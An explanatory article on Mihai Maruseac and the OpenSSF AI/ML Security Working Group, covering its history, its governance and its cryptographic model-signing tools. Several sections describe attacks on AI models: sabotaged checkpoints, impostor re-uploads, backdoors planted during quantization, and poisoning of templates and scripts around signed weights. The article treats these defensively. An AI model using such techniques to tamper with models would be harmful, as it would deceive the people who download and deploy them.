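# Mihai Maruseac and the OpenSSF AI/ML Security Working Group

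## How the working group was founded and what Maruseac does as its lead

Mihai Maruseac is a software engineer who specialises in machine learning security. Since October 2023 he has been one of the elected leads of the AI/ML Security Working Group, a volunteer body in which engineers from competing companies work on securing AI models and the software around them, and on using AI to make other open source software more secure. He took up the role while at Google and now works at OpenAI. The group's main product is a method for cryptographically signing AI models, so that anyone who downloads a model can check who released it and whether its files have changed since.

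The group is part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works on the security of open source software, meaning code that anyone may read, use and change. OpenSSF (2026) describes itself as a cross-industry initiative of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind Linux and many other shared software projects.

### Basic terms

A software supply chain is everything that goes into a piece of software before it runs. Most programs contain some code that their developers wrote and much more that they downloaded, such as libraries and build tools. An attacker who alters one widely used library can reach every program that depends on it. An AI model's supply chain also includes its training data, its training code, the framework that runs it and often an earlier model it was built from. Maruseac explained on an OpenSSF podcast in July 2026 that models are a harder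 case than ordinary packages because nobody can tell from a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) whether it is malicious, and people find out only when somebody runs it.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function computes it from the file's contents, and its length is the same however large the file is (256 bits for the common SHA-256 function). The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A user who knows the right hash can therefore detect any alteration to a downloaded file by recomputing its hash. Knowing the right hash is difficult, though, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash beside it too.

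Digital signatures address that problem. The publisher has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The publisher uses the private key to compute a signature over the file's hash, and users check the signature with the public key. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a signature that passes the check. A valid signature shows that someone holding a particular private key signed exactly this content. It is not evidence that the content is harmless, and it helps only users who know whose key it is.

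OpenSSF's Technical Advisory Council (TAC) approves and oversees working groups and rates their maturity as sandbox, incubating or graduated. According to OpenSSF's June 2026 list, the TAC has nine members, six elected by the community and three appointed by the foundation's Governing Board. A working group can set up special interest groups (SIGs), smaller teams that each take on one subject. SIGs do not need formal TAC approval, so they were a quick way to start work once the working group existed.

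### Maruseac's career

Maruseac earned his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Boston in differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated random noise to results computed from a dataset so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person in it. He then applied the technique to machine learning at a startup, LeapYear according to his GitHub profile (mihaimaruseac). At Google, he created the security team for TensorFlow, the company's open source machine learning framework, and for a time led the whole open source TensorFlow team.

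He moved from there to Google's Open Source Security Team, where he worked on the machine learning supply chain. He was also a maintainer of GUAC, a tool that joins supply chain records into one searchable graph. By the time he stood for election, he had been responsible for a framework that other people built on and had specialized in tracing what software is made of.

Maruseac moved to OpenAI between September 2025 and May 2026. Slides for OpenSSF's *Tech Talk Securing AI Lifecycle* (2025) list him as a staff software engineer at Google. By May 2026, his profile on the Haskell programming language's forum, again under the username mihaimaruseac, listed him as a member of technical staff at OpenAI. In the podcast that OpenSSF published in July, he spoke of the job as something he was "now going to" do, which suggests that he recorded it close to the move. The host still introduced him as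 the working group's lead. The group's charter does not tie the position to an employer, and anyone may take part, even if their company is not an OpenSSF member.

### From first meeting to election, May to October 2023

Fifteen people attended the working group's first meeting, on 19 May 2023, according to the meeting notes in its OpenSSF GitHub repository. Nigel Brown of Stacklok, a software security company, chaired it, and the others included staff of Google, Microsoft, IBM, VMware, Lockheed Martin and the Linux Foundation. Maruseac said that he had experimented with adding AI training to SLSA, an OpenSSF framework of graded requirements for how developers build software and record what they did. The idea was to treat a training run much like a software build, with known inputs and a record of how they became the output.

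After five meetings the members could ask the TAC for official status, and they applied in June. The main obstacle was overlap with the LF AI and Data foundation, the Linux Foundation's existing sister organisation for AI, which had its own ML Security Committee. David A. Wheeler, a security specialist at the Linux Foundation, suggested that LF AI and Data should secure AI components and the OpenSSF group should work out how to bring AI into larger systems securely. If the members had kept to that division, model signing would probably have gone to LF AI and Data.

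The TAC's first feedback was that the group needed a sponsor on the council, a more explicit charter and a clear statement of where its work overlapped with that of others. Sal Kimmich, Jay White of Microsoft and Christine Abernathy of F5 agreed to write a paper defining the scope. In the notes of 5 July, the case for OpenSSF is that it has the security expertise, whereas LF AI and Data exists to speed projects up. The members did not mind which foundation housed the work. They wanted to be a SIG or a working group, "but not nothing", and complained of losing ground to vulnerabilities "every single, sunny, bureaucratic day".

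A week later Brown reported back that TAC members had liked the scope paper but were generally hesitant and did not find the group different enough from existing ones. He first recorded the response as "generally negative", then struck that out and noted that he stood corrected. Attendees discussed continuing without approval, which would have made it hard to get resources, and merging into the LF AI and Data committee. David Edelsohn of IBM asked everyone to stop discussing process and talk about AI security.

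The TAC's doubts had some basis. The group's planned papers made little progress through August, and the notes for 30 August read "Lots of enthusiasm, light on work". But TAC member Zach Steindler of GitHub had started to attend, and coordination with LF AI and Data was under way. The TAC approved the working group on 5 September 2023. According to the next day's notes, the group still needed more focus.

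Maruseac took part in this effort early on but was not the main person behind it. He attended the first meeting and several more by late July, then sent apologies for five in a row, from 9 August to 6 September, while Brown and others completed the application. He gained his position in the election that followed.

That election took two attempts. White argued on 6 September that the group should have a co-lead, and Brown reopened the voting on GitHub, with one page for a lead and another for co-leads. On 27 September the members realised they had accidentally run two separate votes. They could see no clean way to reconcile them, so they crossed out their congratulations to the winners and started again with a two-week deadline. White and Maruseac won as co-leads, and the result was reported on 11 October. The notes include thanks to Brown for getting the group that far and a request that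 he stay.

### What a lead can and cannot decide

The group adopted its charter on 4 March 2024. The charter makes the lead responsible for facilitating discussion, seeking consensus, and putting technical questions to a vote when consensus fails. The lead also coordinates the group's communications, and approves and carries out its procedures for contributing. A co-lead supports the lead and can run discussions and handle communications when the lead is away.

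The group's members together set its direction, approve or remove projects, and appoint representatives to other communities. They can also adopt a budget, subject to the Governing Board's approval. Each member has one vote. A meeting needs at least half of the group's "collaborators" present, and a majority of those attending decides. Collaborators are contributors who can change the group's documents and code and who have been accepted by a majority of the existing collaborators. If a vote cannot settle a matter, the lead may refer it to the TAC. A change to the charter needs the approval of two-thirds of the collaborators and of the TAC.

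So Maruseac cannot commit the group to a project or a standard on his own authority, and he has no staff to direct. The charter gives him something like executive power only over contribution procedures. Any further influence comes less formally, from running the discussion, speaking for the group in public, and doing much of the technical work himself. The technical work can matter a lot in a volunteer group where, as the summer of 2023 showed, documents tend to stall without an active owner.

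The charter distinguishes a lead from a co-lead, but the group has put little emphasis on the distinction. A 2024 episode of OpenSSF's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?*, introduced both White and Maruseac as leads, and in October 2025 the repository listed both as co-chairs. The July 2026 episode called Maruseac "the lead" and did not mention White. OpenSSF's web page for the group lists no leads.

The group's formal status is also inconsistent across the records. It was "incubating" in the September 2023 notes and in the charter, but "officially" at the lower sandbox level in the October 2025 copy of the repository. The TAC's June 2026 list has it as incubating, and since the TAC awards these levels, its list is the better guide to the group's current status. It is unclear whether the group moved down a level and back up, or the repository was wrong.

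### A broad agenda, and how it narrowed

The group has two stated aims, which its members call "security for AI" and "AI for security". Security for AI means protecting models, their data and the systems that train and run them. AI for security means using models to improve other software, for instance by finding vulnerabilities in it. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), the group's quarterly report to the TAC, still lists both aims. It also lists the job of tracking what all the other AI security groups are doing, a job that grew out of the early worries about overlap.

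From the first meeting, participants disagreed about whether the group should work on security for AI at all. Wheeler wanted to begin with using AI to write secure code and find flaws. He said that building AI systems that are themselves secure was a generally unsolved research topic and a much bigger task, which would need serious research funding and which the group might never get to. He was pessimistic because academics had published many defences against adversarial inputs, which attackers craft to make a model go wrong, and he knew of none that fully withstood a strong attack.

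Michael Scovetta of Microsoft drew the opposite conclusion, that the group should take on the harder problem because it was best placed to do so. Maia Hamin of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, agreed with Wheeler on the order of work, since open source developers had a particular stake in tools that scan public code. Somebody then asked about the AI supply chain, particularly attackers who poison training data. Wheeler acknowledged that this part had some real solutions, though it was unsolved in general. In hindsight, this was the most useful exchange of the meeting, because it identified an area of security for AI that engineers could work on without waiting for a research breakthrough.

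The group first planned two broad white papers, one on the landscape of AI security and one on "telemetry", the data that a running system reports about its behaviour and security. Kimmich called the telemetry paper the highest priority in July 2023. By September it had sixteen planned sections, several without an owner, and by late November the members were discussing whether to resume work on it. In October 2025 the repository's files for the two papers were still nearly empty. All nine section files for the landscape paper and fifteen of the sixteen for the telemetry paper contained only a title, and the remaining one had a bulleted outline. Index pages pointed to drafts in Google Docs, but the group had not moved finished text into the repository.

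The group's broad scope was part of the trouble. Its repository lists thirteen areas of interest, from prompt injection (text that an attacker slips into a model's input to steer its output) to AI agents that carry out social engineering. In November 2023 Sarah Evans of Dell asked for a diagram of where AI, open source and security overlap, and warned that without such a "sweet spot" the group risked having little impact. According to the notes of 11 December, much of what members had listed was research, and in most cases they had no solutions.

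Model integrity is the last of those thirteen areas, and usable work on it already existed. In August 2023 someone had asked the group whether anybody had ever signed a machine learning model. Two weeks after his election, Maruseac told the members that Google had been signing models with Sigstore, an OpenSSF project for signing ordinary software, and was about to announce it. By November the security company HiddenLayer and the chip maker Nvidia were also involved, and the aim had become a standard for signing all the files in a model. Maruseac had said in October that his interests were broader, covering both signing the pipeline that produced a model and whether the resulting model was safe.

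The group formally narrowed its scope in early 2024, when members helped answer a request for information from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and found far more topics than they could cover. That April, Maruseac and White (2024) reported in *Spotlight on the OpenSSF AI/ML Working Group* that the group would separate the threats it could defend against now from those it would leave for later, and would concentrate on work that could make a significant difference in a reasonable time. The group also concluded that practical research on securing AI against real attacks urgently needed funding, a view close to Wheeler's a year earlier. After participants from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer presented on signing, the members voted unanimously to create a SIG to develop the technology and promote its adoption.

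Model signing suited a volunteer group because it reused methods that already worked for ordinary software, and three companies had engineers on it. The group was slower to update its roadmap. A 2024 version on OpenSSF's GitHub pages still listed two white papers for the following eighteen months, one for executives and one for practitioners. By October 2025, the roadmap no longer listed the papers and described model signing as the foundation for any supply chain statement about AI.

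Even the narrower agenda ran late. Maruseac and White expected a stable release of the signing software "in the coming weeks", but version 1 came out a year later, in April 2025. The other initiative they invited readers to join, a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities in AI systems, moved even more slowly. In October 2025 the group was exploring whether to set up a special interest group (SIG) for it.

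## How model signing works

Maruseac argues for signing models because it is hard to tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious. Google (2023) compared the task to reverse engineering a compiled program to find malware. Maruseac added on OpenSSF's podcast that models are so large that nobody would bother checking anyway. Users therefore need another reason to trust a model, and a signature can provide part of it.

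### What a signature check would catch

Maruseac described three ways a malicious model can reach users. An insider can tamper with it during training. Someone can compromise the model hub, the website where users download it, such as Hugging Face or Kaggle. Or someone can download a model and upload it again under their own name. He said all three have happened. In one case, interns sabotaged other interns' training run by altering a checkpoint, a saved intermediate state of the model. Training restarted from the altered checkpoint, and the resulting model was less accurate. Security researchers have also put malicious versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face to show users that a familiar name is not enough reason to trust a model.

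Signing works best against a compromised hub. If the publisher signs a model before uploading it, an attacker who later replaces the files cannot sign the new ones in the publisher's name, and users who check the signature will notice the change. The hub can also check the signature at upload and display a "verified" badge. That saves users some work, but it offers little protection if the attacker controls the hub and can display the badge too.

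The re-uploaded copy is harder to catch because the impostor can sign it too, and that signature will be valid. Verification rejects the copy only if the user knows who should have signed the model and specifies that signer.

Whether a signature exposes an insider's tampering depends on when the tampering happens. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which Maruseac co-edited for the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, advises developers to sign as early as possible, since an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. A signature made when training ends would expose that change, but not any earlier tampering. If the interns' employer had signed the final model, the signature would have been valid even though the model was sabotaged. The training system could have caught the sabotage by signing every checkpoint and verifying it before resuming, provided the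 saboteur could not sign checkpoints too.

Google (2025) promised that users could trust a signed model, assuming nobody had compromised the training infrastructure. In 2023, it had listed compromised source code and training among the attacks that signing does not address.

### Signing a model

The group's Python library and command-line tool, model-signing, treats a model as a directory of files. These usually include the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. Signing takes five steps:

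1. The library lists the files in the directory. It leaves out any that the signer chooses to ignore and, by default, those belonging to the version control system Git.
2. It computes a hash of each file. It can also hash a very large file in sections, so that several processors share the work.
3. It puts the file paths and hashes into a list called a manifest.
4. It signs the manifest. The manifest is small even if the model takes up hundreds of gigabytes.
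5. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file, which is called model.sig by default.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the signature file's three layers. The innermost layer is a statement that contains the manifest, written in the format of in-toto, an open standard for claims about software. The second layer is an envelope that holds the statement and its signature. The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds what a verifier needs, such as the signer's certificate.

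Sigstore's descriptions differ on where the hashes go in the statement. The README for *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists the files and their hashes as the statement's "subjects", the things it is about. The library documentation, *model_signing*, puts them in the "predicate", the part that makes the claim. The README is probably out of date on this point, because its sentence closely matches one in Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, a description of the package from before version 1.0. The difference doesn't affect ordinary users, but it matters to anyone writing another tool that reads the format.

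A manifest ties a model's files together and still lets users check them separately. If a publisher signed each file on its own, somebody could combine properly signed files from different versions of a model and every signature would still pass. Signing the whole model as a single block would force a user who needs only some of the files to download and hash all of them. Red Hat also objects that a single block needs a new signature after every small change, but so does a manifest, since changing one file changes its hash and therefore the manifest.

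A signature kept in its own file works for any kind of model. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that putting the signature inside the model would mean adapting an ever-growing number of model formats.

### Verifying a model

To verify a model, the user gives the library the model's directory, the signature file and the identity or key of the expected signer. The library first checks that this signer signed the manifest, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. Verification succeeds only if everything matches.

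The user has to name the signer because the library has no sensible default for it.

The best time to verify a model is just before loading it into memory, since someone could alter the files after an earlier check. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model when it reaches a hub, when a developer selects it for an application, and when someone uses it as an input to train another model.

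### Keyless signing and the alternatives

By default, model-signing uses Sigstore's "keyless" method, in which the signer uses a private key but never has to store it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for models. The signer logs in through a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a short-lived token confirming the signer's identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Automated systems can sign in the same way under their own identities, such as that of a particular GitHub workflow.

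Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log to which entries can be added but not removed. The signature file includes proof that the entry is in the log and the time it was made. A verifier can therefore confirm that the signing happened while the certificate was valid, even years after it expired.

The log also makes an unauthorised signature visible to anybody who is watching, but it does not block one, so Sigstore overstates the protection when it says that a rogue insider cannot release models as if the company had signed them. In its README, Sigstore tells signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity. Keyless signing makes the login account more important, because an attacker who takes it over can sign in its owner's name.

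The library supports three other methods:

- With a bare key pair, the signer keeps a private key and users need to get the public key from somewhere they trust.
- With a certificate, a document that links the key to a named owner accompanies the signature. A certificate authority can issue it, or signers can make their own. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives instructions for this method, in which users download the company's certificate and check its models against it.
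- With a hardware key, the private key stays inside a device such as a USB security key. The library communicates with the device through a standard interface called PKCS #11.

Maruseac recommends Sigstore because signers do not have to look after a key for years or deal with a leak. He supports the other methods because many organisations do not use Sigstore yet. Some already have a signing system and want to add models to it without migrating at the same time. He called this support a "stopgap solution". It causes few compatibility problems because every method uses the same manifest and file format, and only the information for checking the signer differs.

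### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory releases a model with four files and signs it through Sigstore as release@lab.example. A user downloads it, but one byte of the second weight file has changed in transit. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| weights-1.safetensors | 3fa1…c27e | 3fa1…c27e |
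| weights-2.safetensors | 9c07…41bd | b52e…0f93 |
| config.json | 51de…8a60 | 51de…8a60 |
| tokenizer.json | e8b4…72f5 | e8b4…72f5 |

The laboratory's signature on the manifest is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed, but the second file's hash no longer matches, so verification of the whole model fails. Red Hat demonstrated a similar failure by signing one of IBM's Granite models and deleting its configuration file. The tool printed "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch". Since version 1.1.0, the error message has also included details of the cause.

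Verification also fails if the four files are intact but somebody has added a fifth, such as a script called loader.py. All four signed hashes match, but the directory's manifest now has five entries and the signed one has four. IBM therefore tells users to make sure that they have not added, removed or modified any files before they verify its models. Version 1.1.0 introduced an option to ignore unsigned files, which would allow this check to pass. The option is convenient for people who keep their own notes beside a model, but risky if the software that loads the model might also run the script.

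In the third case, a stranger alters the weights, makes a new manifest and signs it as someone@else.example. Every hash matches and the signature is mathematically valid. If the user tells the tool to expect release@lab.example, verification fails because the certificate contains a different identity. But if the user has copied the expected identity from the stranger's download page, the tool reports success. The user therefore needs to get the right identity from a separate source, such as the laboratory's website.

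### Versions so far

Google's October 2023 prototype could sign models with Sigstore and had experimental support for producing SLSA records for smaller models. Signing was not yet fast enough for large language models. Contributors later tried several signature formats to see which worked best for models of different sizes.

Version 1.0, released in April 2025, settled on one format. According to Maruseac, some early adopters had already started using one of the test formats, so the release caused compatibility problems. Version 1.0.1 restored verification of version 0.2 signatures and deliberately reproduced that version's bugs, because existing signatures depended on them.

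Version 1.0.1 also fixed a more serious fault, noted in Sigstore's *Releases*. After a failed verification, the command-line tool could still print that verification had passed and return a success code. An automated system that relied on that code would have accepted a tampered model.

In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (June 2025), Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues published the signature format as a standard separate from the library. The library is written in Python, but developers who package models in containers often prefer Go, and those who need high performance may use C++ or Rust. A written specification lets them build their own tools and test them against the same requirements. Maruseac also hoped standardising the format would prevent another break in compatibility.

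Version 1.1.0 added hardware keys and support for private Sigstore instances, which organisations can run themselves. It also added BLAKE3, a hash function that is usually much faster than SHA-256 on large files. Version 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025, fixed a bug that made signing through the Python interface fail with default settings.

Neither version 1.2 nor version 2 had been released by the July 2026 podcast, in which Maruseac said that 1.2 would come "soon". Some newer features are available in Red Hat's *rh-model-signing*, a preview build released on 27 April 2026 according to PyPI (2026), the main index of Python packages. It can sign models stored as container images and print a single hash for a whole model without signing it.

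### The plan for version 2

Version 2 is meant to handle the growing number of attestations about each model. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, such as that a model achieved a certain score on a test, or that model B is a compressed version of model A. The current format allows only one attestation per file. Maruseac expects that a model with a long history could end up with a few files of weights and tens of files of signatures and attestations.

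In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a contributor with the GitHub username ralphbean gives the example of a model that starts with two files, weights and a configuration. The producer signs the model and adds a record of how it was built and a list of its components. A public hub adds its own signature (a feature that Hugging Face did not have at the time). A company's security team then downloads the model, signs it and attests that it checked the earlier claims. The company's internal registry adds another signature, and its quality team adds test results. The two model files are then accompanied by eight files of signatures and attestations.

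The proposal would put all of them in a single file, model.sigstore.jsonl, with one complete Sigstore bundle on each line. Anyone with something to add appends a line. Each line has its own signature, so different organisations can contribute without trusting one another or sharing a key.

Maruseac acknowledged two weaknesses. Somebody could delete a line, and the remaining signatures would still be valid. Some tools will also encounter kinds of statement they cannot interpret. Skipping these might miss something important, while rejecting them might mean refusing a good model.

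Users could detect deletions if the model's main signature also covered the attestation file. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the same contributor, ralphbean, argues against this because adding a legitimate attestation would then change the file and invalidate the signature. A company might also have good reason to drop attestations it does not need. The contributor instead suggests that users set a policy, such as refusing any model without a build record signed by its producer. This works for attestations that a user knows to expect, but it would not reveal that someone had removed an unexpected one, such as an outside auditor's report of a serious flaw.

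Contributors were still discussing the format in July 2026, and Maruseac said version 2 could not go ahead without it. He also wants the new version to keep supporting existing signatures.

The other planned extension is to sign more than models. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025), presented at a conference in July 2025, proposed covering a model, its datasets and related files in a single manifest. Maruseac has since extended the proposal to files that AI agents rely on, including agent cards, which describe an agent to other agents, and AGENTS.md, a text file of instructions for agents working on a software project. The library already handles any directory of files, so only the statement has to change, to record whether the signed object is a model, a dataset or a set of instructions.

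## Who signs and checks models, and what a signature does not show

Several companies now sign the models they publish, but users mostly have to check the signatures themselves. Nobody appears to have counted how many models are signed or how often anyone checks the signatures.

### Who signs

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025 (Maruseac gives the date as April). It signs each model just before publication, and the catalog shows a "Signed" badge. Some of these models come from other developers. For example, the page for Meta's Llama 3.1 has the badge, but the signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, not that Meta made it. NVIDIA also tells users to download its certificate from the NGC site. An attacker who controlled the site could therefore replace both the certificate and the model, and only users who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate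 would notice.

Kaggle, Google's model hub, has included model signing in released software, but it is unclear whether signing is now on by default. On OpenSSF's podcast in July 2026, Maruseac said that Kaggle's upload library calls model-signing to create a signature, which Kaggle's servers then verify. A year earlier, OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) had called this work an experiment and a "prototyped implementation". Kaggle's *Changelog* shows that the company added signing to its upload library on 31 January 2025 and made it optional two weeks later because of a dependency problem. After version 1.0 of model-signing broke the integration, Kaggle prepared a fix.

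Kaggle's design requires little work from people who upload models. They log in as usual, Kaggle confirms their identity to Sigstore, and the library signs the model during the upload. Access controls determine who may sign for an organisation. But users depend on Kaggle for both the files and the signer's identity, so someone who took over its login system could sign in other people's names.

IBM released signed versions of its Granite 4.0 language models in October 2025. Crouse (2025) reports in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* that IBM called them the first models in the world to be cryptographically signed and certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. NVIDIA had been signing models for half a year by then, so IBM's claim can only be true if it means the first models to be both signed and certified.

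IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still describes signing as experimental and warns of breaking changes. Granite models up to version 4.2 have Sigstore signatures under an IBM email address, while those from 5.0 onwards use a certificate from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. Maruseac, by contrast, sees certificates as a stopgap on the way to Sigstore. IBM also asks users to compare the certificates' fingerprints with the ones it lists, which matters because DigiCert issues certificates to many other organisations.

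The AI company Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it had signed all of its Command models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. It did not need the hub's help because a signature is just another file beside the model. Hugging Face does not seem to have built model signing into its site. Maruseac's July 2026 list of hubs that had adopted it included only NVIDIA's and Kaggle.

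Hugging Face marks signed commits (recorded changes to a repository) as verified. But in *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated thread on its forum, a user complained that there was no common place to find other people's public keys. Someone checking a signature on their own computer could therefore get a different result from the website's.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 2 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 6.6% of those released with weights used safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face itself introduced in 2022. Signing a model takes more effort than choosing a file format, so probably only a small minority of the 2 million are signed.

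### Who checks

NVIDIA and IBM both leave checking to users, who have to install model-signing and run it themselves. Maruseac would like other software to do this for them. PyTorch and JAX, two frameworks for building and running models, could verify a model before loading it and stop if the check failed. Ollama, which downloads a model the first time someone runs it, could also verify the model. In July 2026, Maruseac described these as future work.

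Automatic checking is further along in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Red Hat built an add-on called the model validation operator and donated it to Sigstore. As Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains, an administrator labels a workload and specifies its model, its signature file and the expected signer. When Kubernetes creates the workload, the operator inserts a small program that runs first and verifies the model. If the check fails, the workload does not start.

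If the administrator forgets the label, the model runs unchecked. Adding the label later has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the workload. Sigstore described this early version as alpha software, and Red Hat has since included the operator in one of its products.

Red Hat's operator has not made signature checking routine. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, concluded that companies were signing models but that enforcement at the point of use was still manual. He is an independent researcher who contributes to KServe, a widely used system for serving models on Kubernetes. KServe usually downloads a model after Kubernetes admits the workload, so tools that check software at admission cannot check the model's files. Red Hat's operator can check the files once they are on disk, but it is not involved in the download.

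Kliukovkin proposed putting the check in the part of KServe that downloads the model. In its strict mode, KServe would refuse to start a workload if the signature was wrong, and also if it was missing, since an attacker who controls the storage could delete it. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he published the study.

He also measured how much time hashing would add, using one cloud machine and test files as large as real models. The table gives median times in seconds.

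| Model size | Download only | Hash during download | Hash after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB (about 7 billion parameters) | 190.3 | 190.4 | 203.6 |
| 140 GB (about 70 billion parameters) | 2,220.4 | 2,219.8 | 3,406.8 |

Hashing during the download took almost no extra time because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing the larger model afterwards added 53% to the time because the machine had to read the whole model from disk again. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself, but that time does not grow with the size of the model. Speed is therefore a weak reason not to check models as they arrive.

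Even an automatic check can accept the wrong model. Anything the expected signer has ever signed will pass, so an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older version with a known flaw, or a different model from the same company. Kliukovkin's design therefore also checks the model's name and, where possible, its version. He left open how to ensure the version is recent enough.

### Quantized models

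Many people run a quantized copy of a model rather than the files its developer signed. Quantizing stores each weight in fewer bits (often about 4 instead of 16) so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party usually makes the copy and publishes it in GGUF, a popular file format for running models locally. The developer's signature does not cover the new file.

The third party can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this shows only who signed it. Someone who planted a backdoor while quantizing the model could sign the result just as validly. To confirm that the copy is faithful, a user has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file. Liu and Tsai describe the process as

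Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the quantized file and T is the quantization process. W is the full-precision weights, θ is the recipe, C is the calibration data that guides the rounding, and M is the tokenizer and other non-weight parts. E is the environment in which the quantization tool was built and run, including the compiler and processor type. A user who gets any of these wrong may produce a different file.

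Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that contained no GGUF weights. None recorded everything needed to repeat the process, because all lacked a record of the build environment, for which GGUF has no field. The source weights and calibration data were available for 148.

The 0 out of 198 result reflects missing records, and many of the files may still be reproducible. For four repositories of Qwen models, the published information was not enough to recreate any file in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format. After Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings, seven of the eight files they tried matched exactly on x86 processors, and five of the eight matched on Arm.

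One of these settings was the detailed recipe for models with a hybrid architecture. The other controls whether the compiler combines a multiplication and an addition into one step, which slightly changes the rounding. That can change the scale the quantizer uses for a block of weights, and therefore the bytes it writes. Liu and Tsai found a compiler setting that gave identical output on every platform they tested. It is not the default, though it raised perplexity, a measure of the model's prediction error, by only 0.06%.

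An approximate match is much less useful. Tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for harmless rounding differences, and a targeted edit evaded the statistical test.

The working group plans an attestation that one model is a quantized version of another. This would show who made the claim, but a dishonest publisher could sign a false one. Users could test the claim by repeating the quantization if the attestation also identified the recipe, calibration data and build environment, as Liu and Tsai recommend. Even an exact match would not protect them from a developer who had designed the original weights to become harmful when quantized.

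### Files outside the signature

A model's behaviour also depends on the files around its weights. Templates shape the text that the model receives, and scripts can alter its answer before the user sees it. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) showed that an attacker who controls such files can change what users see without touching the weights. They tested this on fifteen language and vision-language models, both open and closed. A signature that covered only the weights would still be valid after such an attack.

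Arif and colleagues say that signing and checking the whole release prevents the attack but is rarely done on open hubs. The model-signing library covers the whole directory by default. But developers also copy templates and scripts from example notebooks and other repositories, and the model's signature does not cover those.

### The cost of checking at every load

A check during download cannot catch later changes to the files on disk. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue in *Sentry* that systems should ideally check a model every time they use it. This can be slow, because the time needed to hash a model on a CPU grows in proportion to its size. In their tests, hashing GPT2-XL took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, even though the model is small by current standards (1.6 billion parameters).

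Their system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model, once they are in its memory. An ordinary hash function processes data in order, and each step needs the previous step's result. Sentry instead divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks and hashes many of them at once. In its main design, it then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree.

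Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with Sigstore's CPU method on models with 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Their best GPU design was 11 to 269 times faster, with the highest figure for the hash function SHA-3. For the more common SHA-256, the different designs were 1.1 to 30 times faster, a smaller gain because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The CPU method also hashed each model sequentially. The group's own tool, model-signing, can divide a large file among several processors, so Sentry's advantage over it may be smaller still.

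Datasets are harder to check because training shuffles the examples and may mix several sources. Sentry uses hashes that can be added in any order and keeps a running total for each source. Its complete data pipeline ran up to 27 times faster than the CPU version on an image dataset and up to 10 times faster on a text dataset. In small batches, authentication took 13% of the pipeline's time for images (compared with 41% on the CPU) and 5% for text (compared with 76%). However, the totals are complete only after Sentry has processed the whole dataset, so a training run could use altered data before the check failed.

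Sentry works only on NVIDIA's GPUs. Its model check covers only the weights, so configuration files and scripts still need a separate check. The working group has since set up a special interest group on checking models with GPUs.

### Integrity and safety

A model can have a valid signature and still be harmful. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious code went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature. Pearcy recommends both signing and scanning models, and was writing for HiddenLayer, which helped develop model signing and sells a model scanner. A scanner can find malicious code in a model's files but is less help against harmful behaviour that the model learned in training.

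In 2023, Maruseac wanted the resulting model to be safe too. Signing helps only indirectly, by linking evidence about a model to the model people use. A safety test applies to a particular set of files, and a signature lets users confirm that they have those files. The attestations planned for version 2 could also show who ran the test and what it found. Somebody still has to design a good test and run it honestly. The evidence also does not carry over to a copy quantized by a third party, because that copy may behave differently from the version that was tested.

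Signed records could also help after somebody discovers a problem. Maruseac wants to load them into GUAC so a company that withdraws a dataset can find every model trained on it. This would work only if developers had recorded and signed each step from the dataset to the finished model.

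## Links to Google's SAIF and the Coalition for Secure AI, and the group's other projects

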